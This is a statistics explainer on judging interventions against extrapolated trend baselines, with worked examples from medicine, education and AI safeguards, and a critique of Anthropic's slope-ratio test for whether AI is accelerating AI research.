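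Dropping the studies that fail the test can increase the bias in those that remain. When the trends actually differ, a study passes mainly because chance errors made the difference look small. Those errors often affect the later estimate too, because researchers tend to measure both the trend difference and the intervention's effect against the same starting period. In Roth's simulations, the bias was usually larger among the cases that passed, and up to twice as large for the first period after the intervention.

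*Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) finds the same kind of selection in another set of simulations. With 1,000 units, the test detected a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period only 63 per cent of the time. Over four periods, that drift adds up to 0.2 standard deviations, as large as the treatment effect the paper uses to study other tests. The simulations that passed the test had too many false positives when the treatment had no effect.

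Accelerating trends are especially hard to catch. Suppose the true trend in an agent's violations departs from a straight line by an amount that doubles every month. The departure might be 0.25, 0.5 and 1 violation in the three months before a safeguard, too small for anyone to notice, and then 2, 4 and 8 in the three months after it. An accelerating capability metric could distort the evaluation of a pause in the same way.

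Roth acknowledges that his sample may exaggerate the problem, because journals may prefer papers whose tests found no difference in earlier trends, and imprecise tests are more likely to find none. More precise data would not remove every difficulty, however. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) notes that even perfectly parallel earlier trends do not guarantee parallel later ones. *When Should Pre-trends Be Parallel?* adds that what the test means depends on how units came to be treated. If a company adds a safeguard because it expects riskier work next month, data from earlier months will show no sign of the increase in risk.

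### Shifting the burden of proof

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the trends differ by enough to matter, and requires evidence that they don't. Bilinski and Hatfield (2018), in *Nothing to See Here?*, borrow the idea from drug trials, where a manufacturer may need to show that a new treatment is no worse than the old one. They reviewed 51 studies in two leading medical journals. In 27, the researchers judged the trends parallel just by looking at them, and in 18 they relied on a non-significant difference in slopes.

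Bilinski and Hatfield estimate the effect twice, once assuming parallel trends and once allowing them to differ, and test whether the two estimates are close. The allowed gap between the estimates is therefore in units that a decision-maker can understand. In their basic model, the gap equals half the number of periods times the difference in slope, so with 12 months of data, a difference in slope of 0.5 violations a month changes the estimated effect by 3 violations.

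For a single metric, the evaluator could estimate the effect against a straight baseline and against a curved one, then compare the two estimates. Suppose the company can tolerate an error of 1 violation, and the estimates differ by 0.4 with a standard error of 1.5. An ordinary test finds no significant difference, so the straight line passes. Under an equivalence test at the 5 per cent level, the line passes only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies between −1 and 1. The interval runs from −2.1 to 2.9, so the line fails. If the standard error were 0.3, the interval would be −0.1 to 0.9 and the line would pass. Noisy data therefore make an equivalence test harder to pass and an ordinary test easier.

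*Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) applies equivalence tests to the data from a well-known 2004 study of policing and crime. It concludes that the study's estimated effects may result from differences in trends that the usual tests could not detect.

Whether an equivalence test avoids the selection problem depends on the errors. Bilinski and Hatfield show that screening studies with their test adds no bias if the errors are independent and normally distributed and the more flexible model is correct. If the errors are autocorrelated, as is common in monthly AI metrics, the added bias is small only under certain conditions. Roth also warns that knowing how large a difference the data can rule out does not guarantee a valid margin of error for the effect.

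In *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, Mikhaeil and Harshaw try to supply that guarantee. They assume that if the earlier difference in trends was below a limit set in advance, the later difference will be no worse. They widen the confidence interval to allow for a difference of that size. In an example from Vietnam, which abolished some district councils in a pilot scheme, two outcomes passed the test and had intervals that included zero. A third, the presence of agricultural centres, failed, so they did not report an effect for it.

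### How far could the trend have bent?

The evaluator can also skip the pass-or-fail decision and work out how much the trend would have had to change for the effect to disappear. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, developed this for studies with a comparison group, but the arithmetic also works for a single metric. Let δₜ be the distance between the path without the intervention and the extended old line. One of their restrictions limits how much the slope can change from one period to the next:

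|(δₜ₊₁ − δₜ) − (δₜ − δₜ₋₁)| ≤ M

If M is 0, the pre-intervention trend would have continued exactly without the intervention. As M rises, the trend could have departed further from that path, so the range of possible effects widens. The evaluator reports the smallest M at which that range includes zero.

In the invented safeguard example, the count in the third month was 21, 3 below the projection. If the decline would have steepened from 2 violations a month to 3 without the safeguard, the count would have reached 21 anyway, and the safeguard had no effect on that month's count.

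That calculation is for one lasting bend, but the formula allows a new bend of up to M every month. The slope can therefore keep steepening, so a smaller M is enough to cancel the effect.

| Month after the safeguard | Effect against the old line | Single bend that cancels it | Value of M that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 fewer violations | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 3 fewer | 1.5 | 1 |
| Third | 3 fewer | 1 | 0.5 |

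With M at 0.5, the monthly decline could grow to 2.5, 3 and 3.5 violations, which again brings the count to 21 by the third month. The same effect of 3 is therefore much easier to explain away in the third month than in the first. These figures leave out the uncertainty in estimating the old slope. Rambachan and Roth's confidence intervals include it, so with real data the effect would stop being statistically significant at an even smaller M.

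The evaluator still has to decide which values of M are plausible, and the metric's history is one guide. Rambachan and Roth offer versions of their method that limit later departures to some multiple of the largest earlier one. The six months before the safeguard contain no bends, so this standard absurdly treats the old line as certain to continue. But in the longer record used earlier, which adds six months at a constant 40 violations, the slope changed from 0 to −2 in a single month. A bend half that size would cancel the third-month effect, so the evaluator should not be confident in that effect.

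Knowing what affects the metric can narrow the range further. If engineers were already working on other fixes, the decline could plausibly have become steeper but not shallower, so the evaluator could consider only downward bends.

### Choices to fix in advance

All these tests are much less useful if the evaluator chooses the baseline after seeing the result. Two possible windows, two scales and three metrics give 12 analyses. If they were independent and the intervention did nothing, there would be a 46 per cent chance that at least one was significant at the 5 per cent level. Real analyses overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

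Writing down the window, scale and metric before the intervention prevents an evaluator from picking the combination that makes it look most effective. The plan should also give the intervention's start date, the length of the evaluation, the placebo dates and the largest bend in the trend considered plausible. The baseline can still be wrong, because a window chosen in advance can still be a bad one. If the results are already public, the evaluator cannot choose blind and should report every reasonable combination instead.

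### Tests that short series rule out

Many AI metrics have fewer than ten observations before an intervention. Several of the tests then can't be run, or can be run but give little useful information. The next table is for a series of nine monthly values, six of which are needed to fit the first trend line.

| Test | With nine monthly values |
|---|---|
| Persistence within the series | Eight monthly changes, so the bias and the random error are both too large |
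| Persistence across series | Possible if there are enough comparable series |
| Placebo dates | Three one-month forecasts, so p cannot be below 0.25 |
| Coverage of the intervals | Impossible to judge from three forecasts |
| Break at an unknown date | Unreliable, because the standard thresholds assume a long series |
| Equivalence test | Possible, but the data will rarely be precise enough to pass |
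| Limits on how far the trend bends | Possible, but the plausible bend has to come from other evidence |

Measuring more often helps less than the larger number of values suggests. Nine months of weekly data contain about 39 values, enough to run a break test or make 19 one-week forecasts. Those forecasts show whether the baseline works a week ahead, but they contain almost no information about whether a nine-month trend will last another six months, which is what someone evaluating a six-month pause needs to know.

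## How do trend baselines compare with randomised trials, and what does a comparison group add?

A randomised trial can give a trustworthy estimate for checking a trend baseline. Researchers randomly choose who gets the intervention, so the people who don't, called the control group, show roughly how the others would have fared without it. In a within-study comparison, an analyst sets the control group aside, estimates the effect from the treated group's past, and compares that estimate with the trial's.

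Baicker and Svoronos (2019), in *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, propose that a gap between the trend-baseline and randomised estimates matters in practice if a programme that changed the outcome by that much would count as a success. If the gap is that large and statistically significant, the trend baseline has failed. If it is that large but not significant, the comparison is too imprecise to tell whether the baseline has failed.

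### The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment

In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The state drew 30,000 names from a waiting list of 90,000. Baicker, who helped lead the original trial, and Svoronos used records from 12 emergency departments in the Portland area, which covered 24,646 people on the list, including 9,626 lottery winners.

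Over about the next 19 months, people who had not won averaged 1.022 emergency visits. Winning raised this by 0.101 visits, or about 10 per cent, with a standard error of 0.029. Many winners never enrolled. For those who enrolled because they had won, the estimated increase was 0.408 visits.

For the trend baseline, Baicker and Svoronos kept only the winners and counted their visits in two-week periods, 31 before the lottery and 41 after it. They fitted a segmented regression with Newey-West standard errors:

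visits per person = 0.0210 + 0.000241t − 0.000828xₜ − 0.000300xₜ(t − T)

Visits had been rising before the lottery, and afterwards they drifted down. Adding up the gaps between the two lines over all 41 periods gives the total effect:

total effect = 41 × (−0.000828) + (0 + 1 + … + 40) × (−0.000300) = −0.034 − 0.246 = −0.280

An evaluator without the control group would therefore have reported that Medicaid reduced emergency visits by 0.280 per person. That estimate is more than three standard errors from zero and in the wrong direction. Nearly 90 per cent of the false reduction comes from the change in slope. Extending the pre-lottery trend implies that the winners would have made about 1.37 visits each without the lottery, but the control group made 1.02.

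Baicker and Svoronos then tried several corrections. They controlled for flu cases, since a bad winter might have pushed up visits before the lottery. They also aligned the data by the date each winner heard the result, because the state sent notifications in eight rounds between March and September. Finally, they modelled the sign-up period, from January 2008 until the first draw in March, as a separate segment.

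| Method | Estimated effect on visits per person | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | +0.101 | 0.029 |
| Trend baseline | −0.280 | 0.087 |
| Trend baseline, controlling for flu | −0.291 | 0.104 |
| Trend baseline, by notification date | −0.228 | 0.056 |
| Trend baseline, sign-up period separate | −0.069 | 0.083 |
| Simple before-and-after comparison | +0.037 | 0.012 |

The flu and notification corrections made little difference, and allowing the trend to curve moved the estimate further from the trial's. Separating the sign-up period removed more than half of the error. Baicker and Svoronos still count this version as a failure because its estimate has the wrong sign. But the estimate differs from the trial's by 0.169, with a standard error of 0.116, so by their own criteria this version is inconclusive.

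### Why the old trend misled

During the sign-up period, hospitals were probably encouraging uninsured emergency patients to enter the lottery, and people who had just needed care had a good reason to want insurance. The list therefore contained unusually many people with recent visits, and the winners' visits spiked in the five periods before the lottery. Much of that spike would have faded even without insurance, through regression to the mean.

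Economists call this pattern Ashenfelter's dip, after a study of job training. Trainees' earnings fell shortly before they joined, because many of them had just lost their jobs. A temporary dip or spike distorts any comparison with the past, but it can distort a trend baseline more than it distorts a simple average.

Suppose two groups of trainees normally earn 100 a quarter, and both return to 100 after a course that has no effect. In the year before the course, one group earned 80 every quarter and the other earned 95, 85, 75 and 65. Both averaged 80, so a before-and-after comparison gives an estimated effect of 20 for each group. A trend baseline also gives 20 for the first group. For the second, it extends the fall to 55, 45, 35 and 25, an average of 40, so the estimated effect is 60.

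The Oregon results fit this explanation. The before-and-after comparison underestimated the increase in visits but had the right sign. A search for a break at an unknown date found the largest one at 31 December 2007, just as sign-up began, rather than at the lottery. An evaluator could have run that search without a control group, and the result would have been a clear warning.

Baicker and Svoronos also blame the instability of emergency visits. They found 11 significant breaks in the 31 periods before the lottery, although some may be false alarms because they tested many dates separately. In yearly statewide data ending in 2010, a break at 2008 gave a large and highly significant downward change in slope. With three more years of data, the change was close to zero.

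The Oregon data easily met the usual standards for this kind of study, which include at least 12 observations on each side of the intervention. Three of the four versions of the trend baseline showed a large, significant reduction. Baicker and Svoronos conclude that whether to use a trend baseline at all matters more than how to fit it. Their conclusion is mostly persuasive, though the one correction based on how people entered the lottery helped considerably.

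### Nine health service interventions

An earlier set of comparisons was much more favourable to trend baselines. For *A reanalysis of cluster randomized trials showed interrupted time-series studies were valuable* (2015), Fretheim, Zhang and colleagues looked for trials that had randomised whole clinics, hospitals or care homes. They read 524 reports, obtained 19 data sets and could use eight, one of which came from a trial of two interventions. They covered the published results with sticky notes while doing their own analysis.

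For each intervention, Fretheim and colleagues fitted a trend to the treated group alone and measured the effect halfway through the period after the intervention. In eight of the nine comparisons, the 95 per cent confidence interval for this effect overlapped with the trial's.

But overlap is a lenient standard, because imprecise estimates overlap easily. Only four of the trials had at least six observations both before and after the intervention, the minimum that Fretheim and colleagues consider reliable, so those four deserve the most weight. One of the others had only three beforehand.

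Two of them clearly succeeded. An electronic alert led doctors to record many more of their patients' health problems, and a programme of visits and reminders increased prescriptions of a recommended blood pressure drug. Both effects were immediate, and the trend baseline and the trial gave similar estimates. The trend analysis also showed the alert's effect fading, which a standard trial analysis would have missed because it compares averages. The effect probably faded because doctors had first worked through a backlog of unrecorded problems.

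The third is harder to call a success. It tested special hospital units for patients with chest pain and measured the share of these patients admitted to hospital. The trial estimate was an increase of 1.5 percentage points (interval −2.7 to 5.8), while the trend baseline gave a reduction of 5.2 points (interval −9.0 to −1.3). The intervals overlap, but the trial shows no clear effect and the trend baseline shows a significant benefit. The difference between the two estimates would be significant at the 5 per cent level if they were independent, but both use the same treated hospitals, so this is only a rough check. The trial may not be the better guide, because admissions were already rising slightly in the treated hospitals and falling slightly in the others, and the standard analysis ignored those trends.

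Fretheim and colleagues report that the fourth was the exception. Laboratories in England had begun adding short educational messages to the diabetes test results they sent to family doctors. The share of tests that met a blood sugar target had been falling, and the fall stopped when the messages began. Judged against the earlier trend alone, the messages appear to have helped. But the fall stopped at the same time among doctors who received no messages, for unknown reasons. When Fretheim and colleagues subtracted the control group's figures from the treated group's and analysed the difference, the result was close to the trial's.

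Baicker and Svoronos attribute this correction to a non-random comparison group, but Fretheim and colleagues used the trial's randomised control group. Evaluators without a trial will rarely have such a good comparison group.

### What separates the successes from the failure

The most important difference is probably what determined when people were treated. In Oregon, individuals put themselves forward, often just after an emergency visit, and emergency visits were the outcome under study. In the trials that Fretheim and colleagues used, whole organisations took part, so individual patients had less opportunity to select themselves into treatment because of a recent bad spell. Baicker and Svoronos suggest not relying on a trend baseline alone for any programme that targets people based on the outcome it is meant to change.

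The size and timing of the effect also matter. The alert and the prescribing programme caused sudden jumps, which are hard to confuse with a slow drift. In Oregon the immediate change was small and not significant, and the false effect built up as the observed and projected trends moved apart. The projection also covered 41 periods but was based on only 31.

A company that adds a safeguard to every AI agent on a date fixed long in advance is closer to the successful cases. If it adds the safeguard only to agents whose rule violations have just spiked, its position is much like Oregon's. The earlier trend would rise too steeply, so even a useless safeguard would seem to prevent a growing number of violations each month.

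### How a comparison series changes the assumption

A lone trend baseline assumes that the old trend would have continued. With a comparison series, the evaluator can allow both trends to change, as long as the two series would have departed from their trends alike. The estimated effect is then:

effect = (treated series − its projection) − (comparison series − its projection)

In the invented safeguard example, there were 25, 23 and 21 violations per 1,000 sessions in the three months after the safeguard, each 3 below the projection. Suppose the company has a second agent without the safeguard. Its violations fell by 1 a month over the first six months, from 25 to 20 per 1,000 sessions, so the projection for the next three months was 19, 18 and 17. The actual figures were 17, 16 and 15, each 2 below the projection. If an update to the underlying AI model lowered both agents' figures by 2,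 the safeguard prevented 1 violation per 1,000 sessions, not 3.

This design is a controlled, or comparative, interrupted time series. A simpler design, difference-in-differences, compares the change in the treated group's average with that in the comparison group's, and assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the intervention. The first agent's average fell by 12 violations and the second's by 6.5, so the estimated effect is 5.5 fewer violations. That estimate is too high if the separate trends would have continued, because the first agent's violations were already falling by one more per month than the second's.

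*Comparative Interrupted Time Series*, another page of CausalPy's documentation, uses a regression to predict the treated series from the comparison series. In the first six months, the first agent's count fell by 2 for every fall of 1 in the second agent's. The regression applies the same ratio to later months, so it predicts a drop of 4 in the first agent's count from the unexpected drop of 2 in the second's.

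Synthetic control averages several comparison units, using weights that sum to 1 and make the average match the treated unit before the intervention. Suppose a third agent's violations fell by 3 a month, from 55 to 40, over the first six months, and were 35, 32 and 29 in the next three. If the second and third agents each get a weight of one half, their average equals the first agent's violations in each of the first six months and is 26, 24 and 22 in the next three.

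| Method | What the evaluator assumes would have happened without the safeguard | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lone trend baseline | The first agent's trend would have continued | 3 fewer violations |
| Difference-in-differences | Both agents' averages would have fallen equally | 5.5 fewer |
| Controlled series with separate trends | Both agents would have departed from trend by the same number | 1 fewer |
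| Regression on the comparison series | The first agent would have changed twice as much as the second | 1 more |
| Synthetic control | The blend of agents would have kept matching the first agent | 1 fewer |

A comparison series therefore replaces one untestable assumption with another, and the result can still depend heavily on which version of the assumption the evaluator chooses. CausalPy warns that a high correlation between the two series does not by itself justify difference-in-differences. The first two agents' counts were perfectly correlated before the safeguard, yet the gap between them narrowed every month. A pre-trend test can reveal such narrowing.

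A comparison series can also add noise. If chance departures from trend have variance σ² in both series and a correlation of r, then subtracting one from the other gives:

variance of the difference = 2σ²(1 − r)

This variance is below σ² only if the correlation r is above 0.5. The same algebra determines when a past rate of change predicts better than the mean. In the chest pain trial, adding the control hospitals to the trend analysis widened the confidence interval from 7.7 to 13 percentage points. A comparison series is most useful when large shocks affect both units, as in the diabetes trial.

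### How well comparison groups do in schools

Education is a convenient field for testing these designs because many schools have comparable exam results over many years. St. Clair, Cook and Hallberg (2014), in *Examining the Internal Validity and Statistical Precision of the Comparative Interrupted Time Series Design*, compared the treated schools from a randomised experiment with schools outside it, using six rounds of earlier tests. The estimates were extremely close to the experiment's. Using more rounds of earlier tests helped when the model correctly described how the two groups' trends differed, but could increase the bias when it did not.

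The same researchers report three further comparisons in *The Validity and Precision of the Comparative Interrupted Time Series Design* (2016). They found no bias where the difference in earlier trends was clear and easy to model. Where it was volatile, agreement with the trial was mixed, and matching schools on both earlier scores and demographics worked best. Sims, Anders and Zieger (2022) report in *The Internal Validity of the School-Level Comparative Interrupted Time Series Design* that the estimates in the two stable cases differed from the trial's by 0.01 to 0.07 standard deviations, measured on school averages. The third differed by much more.

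Sims and colleagues added four comparisons from England. They chose a model for each by looking at the earlier trends and projected only one year ahead. Their estimates differed from the trial results by 0.03 standard deviations in the two cases with parallel trends, and by 0.07 and 0.13 in the two with curved, non-parallel trends. The average difference was 0.03 when positive and negative differences were allowed to cancel.

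That average is less reassuring than it looks because the trials themselves were imprecise, with standard errors of 0.10 to 0.84. When Sims and colleagues gave more weight to the more precise comparisons, the average difference rose to 0.11, with a standard error of up to 0.10. That result is compatible with a bias as large as any of the effects in the four trials. They also acknowledge that they did not always pick the model that came closest to the trial.

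Larger collections of studies support cautious optimism. Coopersmith and colleagues (2022), in *Internal and External Validity of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design*, combined 12 studies and put the average bias between −0.01 and 0.042 standard deviations. Because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, a small average bias doesn't guarantee a small error in any single evaluation. According to Sims and colleagues, however, 11 of the 12 estimates were within 0.1 standard deviations of the benchmark. These studies all tested designs with comparison groups, so they provide little evidence about how reliable a trend is on its own.

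A poorly chosen comparison group can still give badly wrong results. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde compared people in a randomised trial of job training with people from national surveys, and the results were far from the trial's. Critics pointed out that the survey respondents lived in different areas from the trainees. In Oregon, too, a comparison group would have had to share the treated group's spike in visits to remove it, as Baicker and Svoronos note. Portland residents who never joined the waiting list would not have shown that spike, so subtracting their trend would have left most of the error in place.

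### When the comparison unit reacts

All of these designs also assume that the intervention does not affect the comparison unit. If it does, which researchers call contamination or spillover, the evaluator subtracts part of the intervention's effect.

Suppose instead that the invented example had no model update and the safeguard prevented 3 violations per 1,000 sessions. Suppose also that engineers then copied some of its rules to the second agent, which reduced that agent's violations by 2. The counts for both agents would be the same as before, so the controlled series would again give an effect of 1. We therefore couldn't tell from the data whether the safeguard was weak and an update helped, or the safeguard was strong and its benefits spread to the second agent.

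The size of the distortion from spillover depends on the method. Spillover lowers the estimated reduction by 2 violations in both difference-in-differences (from 7.5 to 5.5) and the controlled series with separate trends (from 3 to 1). The difference-in-differences estimate is still too high because it ignores the first agent's faster earlier improvement. The regression doubles the second agent's drop, so its estimate moves by 4, from 3 fewer violations to 1 more, which makes a useful safeguard look harmful. Synthetic control gives the second agent a weight of one half, so if the third agent did not react, the estimated reduction falls by only 1, from 3 to 2. Spreading the weight over several units limits the error from any one of them, but does not help if they all react.

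The comparison can also overstate the effect. If the safeguard blocks risky requests and users take them to the second agent, that agent's violations will rise. If they rise by 2, the controlled series would give an effect of 5 instead of 3. The company might then expand a safeguard that had moved some violations to the second agent. The same problem could arise when rival AI developers are the comparison group for a pause, since they may change their own plans in response.

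Pre-trend tests cannot detect contamination that begins with the intervention, so the evaluator has to look for ways the effect could spread to the comparison group. In one trial that Fretheim and colleagues reanalysed, half of the medical practices received help with treating sore throats and the other half with urinary infections. Each half served as the other's control group, and antibiotic use was an outcome for both. If advice about one illness made doctors more careful with antibiotics in general, both groups would have improved and the comparison would have understated the benefit.

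Choosing a more distant comparison unit reduces the risk that the intervention affects it too, but distant units are usually less similar to the treated ones. Sims and colleagues chose schools in the same regions as the treated schools because they were more likely to be similar, but neighbouring schools are also more likely to share staff and ideas. An evaluator can repeat the analysis without the comparison units most exposed to the intervention. If the estimated effect grows, those units may have been benefiting from the intervention.

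## Can a trend baseline show that AI progress has sped up or slowed down?

The leading AI developers watch and copy one another, so none of them is a good comparison group for the others. Most claims that AI progress has sped up or slowed down therefore compare a single series with its own past. Anthropic publishes one of the most detailed tests of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, requires the company to judge whether AI is dramatically accelerating AI research, which Anthropic takes to mean roughly two years of progress in one year. Since April 2026 it has based part of that judgement on a slope ratio, the rate of change in a recent window divided by the rate in an earlier one.

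### How Anthropic calculates the slope ratio

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners, Anthropic describes its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Both versions use item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare pupils who sat different exams. In its standard form, the method estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark at the same time:

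share of benchmark passed = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the share of items passed rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the items. If s is 0.1, a model 11 points above the difficulty passes three quarters. A model can get a score from any subset of the benchmarks, and the index can keep rising after the easier benchmarks have reached their ceiling.

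To calculate the ratio, Anthropic takes the best configuration of each of its own models and drops any model that did not beat all the earlier ones. It then chooses a breakpoint, fits one line to the models before it and another to the models after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

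*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind both ends of that range. The rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with another breakpoint. The slopes before the breakpoints are almost the same, so nearly all of the difference comes from the slopes after them, which depend on very few models.

A single jump can produce a range like this even if the underlying rate never changes. Suppose an index rises by g points a year, and the newest model is J points above the old line. If the later line runs straight from a breakpoint on the old line to the newest model, L years afterwards, then:

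slope ratio = 1 + J/(gL)

A shorter window spreads the same jump over less time. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 4.7 provides realistic values. It puts the old slope at 13.6 points a year, based on eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview at 5.8 points above that line.

| Length of the later window | Slope ratio from a 5.8-point jump |
|---|---|
| One year | 1.4 |
| Six months | 1.9 |
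| Three months | 2.7 |
| Two months | 3.6 |

Anthropic's lines are fitted to the data and need not pass through the breakpoint, so the match with its published range is only approximate. But the ratio clearly cannot distinguish a lasting increase in speed from one good model. The ratio's range also spans the twofold threshold, so Anthropic could not have determined from the ratio alone whether progress had doubled in speed.

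The earlier slope is also uncertain. At 13.6 points a year, it is about 2 points lower than the earlier slopes in the April calculation, possibly because Anthropic re-estimated the scores or fitted the line to a different set of models. If the later slope had stayed at 28.8, this difference would have raised the ratio from 1.86 to 2.1.

The ratio also depends on how the index spaces its scores. Stretching only the upper end of the scale would change the ratio, although multiplying every score by a constant would not. Going from 150 to 160 may not take as much research as going from 130 to 140. According to Anthropic, most benchmarks in the index are too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score depends heavily on the few hard ones.

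### Is a jump of 5.8 points unusual?

Anthropic argues that its earlier trend was steady enough to detect a meaningful departure. If a line is fitted to eight evenly spaced models with independent errors, the next model at the same spacing has to miss the line by about 3.1 times the typical scatter around it to be significant at the 5 per cent level. A gap of 5.8 points is therefore significant only if the earlier models typically fell within about 1.9 points of the line. That is plausible for a series that looks this straight, but autocorrelation would make the requirement stricter.

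Anthropic also ran a walk-forward check, a form of placebo test. It re-estimated the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. But there were only eight earlier models, and each line needs at least three to fit, which leaves five placebo dates. The p-value therefore could not be below 1/6, even if Mythos Preview had the largest departure from the trend.

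Anthropic tested whether the result depended on particular data by removing groups of benchmarks and models and recalculating the ratio. It describes the ratio as relatively stable in these tests, but also concludes that the size of the bend varies significantly with the data and method. It is most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

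### Later models suggest a jump

A change in slope at Mythos Preview would have put later models further and further above the old line, while a single jump would have left them about the same distance above it.

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos Preview card and scored only 1.0 point above the old trend line. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) lists it at 157 on Epoch's public index, one point above Anthropic's February 2026 model. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25. On that smaller set, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, between Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. Neither Opus model set a new record, so the slope ratio excludes both.

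Claude Mythos 5 did set a record in June, with a score of 161.3. By then, Anthropic had revised Mythos Preview's score to 158.9. If Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend line, the line was at 153.1 in early April and rises from there by 13.6 points a year. The last column of the next table assumes that progress continued at twice that rate from April.

| Model | Score | Old line on that date | Gap | Gap if the pace had doubled |
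|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | 158.9 | 153.1 | +5.8 | +5.8 |
| Mythos 5 (June) | 161.3 | 155.5 | +5.8 | +8.1 |
| Opus 5 (July) | 162.1 | 157.1 | +5.0 | +9.8 |

The gap has not grown, which supports Anthropic's reading that the old trend simply shifted upwards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models' capabilities, also tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Anthropic's card quotes METR's view that the results were consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement". This is only weak confirmation, because METR relied partly on information from Anthropic and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

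The later scores do not rule out a faster pace, however. If the pace had doubled in April, Opus 5 would have been at about 166.9, which is still within its 95 per cent interval of 158.0 to 167.3. These intervals are probably too narrow as well. Anthropic recalculates the index 100 times, each time using a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks, and reports the range of the results. For a simple average, the variance of such results is:

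variance of the recalculated averages = (s²/n) × (1 − 0.8)/0.8 = (s²/n)/4

Here s²/n is the variance that an average of n benchmarks would have if the whole set were drawn anew each time. Any two recalculations share most of their benchmarks, so their results vary only half as much as those from new sets. The index is more complicated than an average, but the same problem should apply.

Anthropic left Opus 5 out of the slope ratio as a non-frontier model because its score, though nominally the highest so far, was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. By that standard, Mythos 5 might have been left out too, since its interval overlaps with Mythos Preview's. Including Opus 5 would probably have weakened the case for acceleration, because the best score rose by only about 3.2 points between April and July, a rate of about 11 points a year.

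Opus 5 was also the first model in the Opus line to score above the old trend. Anthropic does not see this as a further change in slope, but calls the evidence inconclusive. One possible explanation is that the advance behind Mythos Preview took a few months to reach the Opus models.

More generally, treating the jump as a new starting point is a problem because jumps can add up. If a jump of 5.8 points came every five months, the average pace would double, even though the line between jumps never became steeper. An analyst who shifted the baseline up after each jump would never report an acceleration. The average pace over several years, including the jumps, would be a better guide.

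### Was AI responsible for the jump?

Anthropic is concerned about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. More staff or computing power could also speed up progress, so Anthropic uses the trend mainly to rule out a speedup caused by AI. It reasons that if progress has not sped up, AI cannot have sped it up.

This reasoning works only if nothing else slowed progress. If AI assistance added 5 points a year while a shortage of computing power took 5 away, the trend would not change. With so few models, the test may also be too imprecise to detect an acceleration.

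The overall trend did appear to speed up with Mythos Preview, but Anthropic gave four reasons for not crediting AI. The most direct is that the people who made the key advances told interviewers they had made them without significant help from AI. If that is right, it answers the question much better than any trend could. But the public cannot check the claim because Anthropic considers the details of the research too sensitive to publish, although some external reviewers received more information.

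Anthropic also points out that the trend reflects the effects of past models. A jump at Mythos Preview would reflect help from earlier models, while Mythos Preview's own contribution would appear only in its successors. This is a fair defence of the verdict on that model, but it makes the slope ratio a poor early warning, because a model could speed up research for months before its effects appeared in the index.

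Another argument uses a survey in which technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculates that this speeds up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimates that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. If the relationship has a constant elasticity, ε, then:

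speed-up in overall progress = (gain in productivity)^ε

If a fortyfold gain is needed to double the pace, ε is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3. But if ε were 0.5, the fourfold gain would double the pace and Anthropic would reach its threshold. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on ε, which is hard to measure and might change as AI takes over more kinds of research work. It also depends on whether staff can judge their own productivity.

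Finally, Anthropic followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution. It found that each contribution was real but smaller or different than it first seemed. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, since it checked only the positive claims. The model could also have helped more in some cases than staff realised.

Anthropic based its verdict mainly on daily experience rather than on any of these reasons. That experience suggested that the model could not replace the company's researchers, especially senior ones. For Opus 5, Anthropic also had a useful separate check in its internal records. Staff should have started using the model much more if it had been a larger practical advance than its score implied, and the records showed no sign of this.

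Anthropic hasn't published most of its other measures of research acceleration. In June it described the effect of AI assistance as "well short" of a sustained doubling of progress, and in July as just "short" of one. The change in wording may mean nothing, but outsiders can't tell without the figures.

### What outside reviewers thought

METR (2026) reviewed an earlier stage of this work, the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. That report covers Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so the review does not cover Mythos Preview or its slope ratio. METR agreed that the risk of these models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this. It based its own view on other evidence, including its tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important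 field of research.

Most of the criticism in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concerns a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR points out that the lowest probability they could give that the model would match an entry-level researcher within three months was "below 50 per cent". An employee who thought the chance was 45 per cent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Five employees initially gave higher answers, and Anthropic followed up only with them, which METR warns could bias the results towards lower risk. In METR's experience, people are also poor judges of how much AI affects their own work.

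The same doubts apply to the later survey on Mythos Preview. One of its 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four others gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Figures such as the fourfold productivity gain deserve similar caution.

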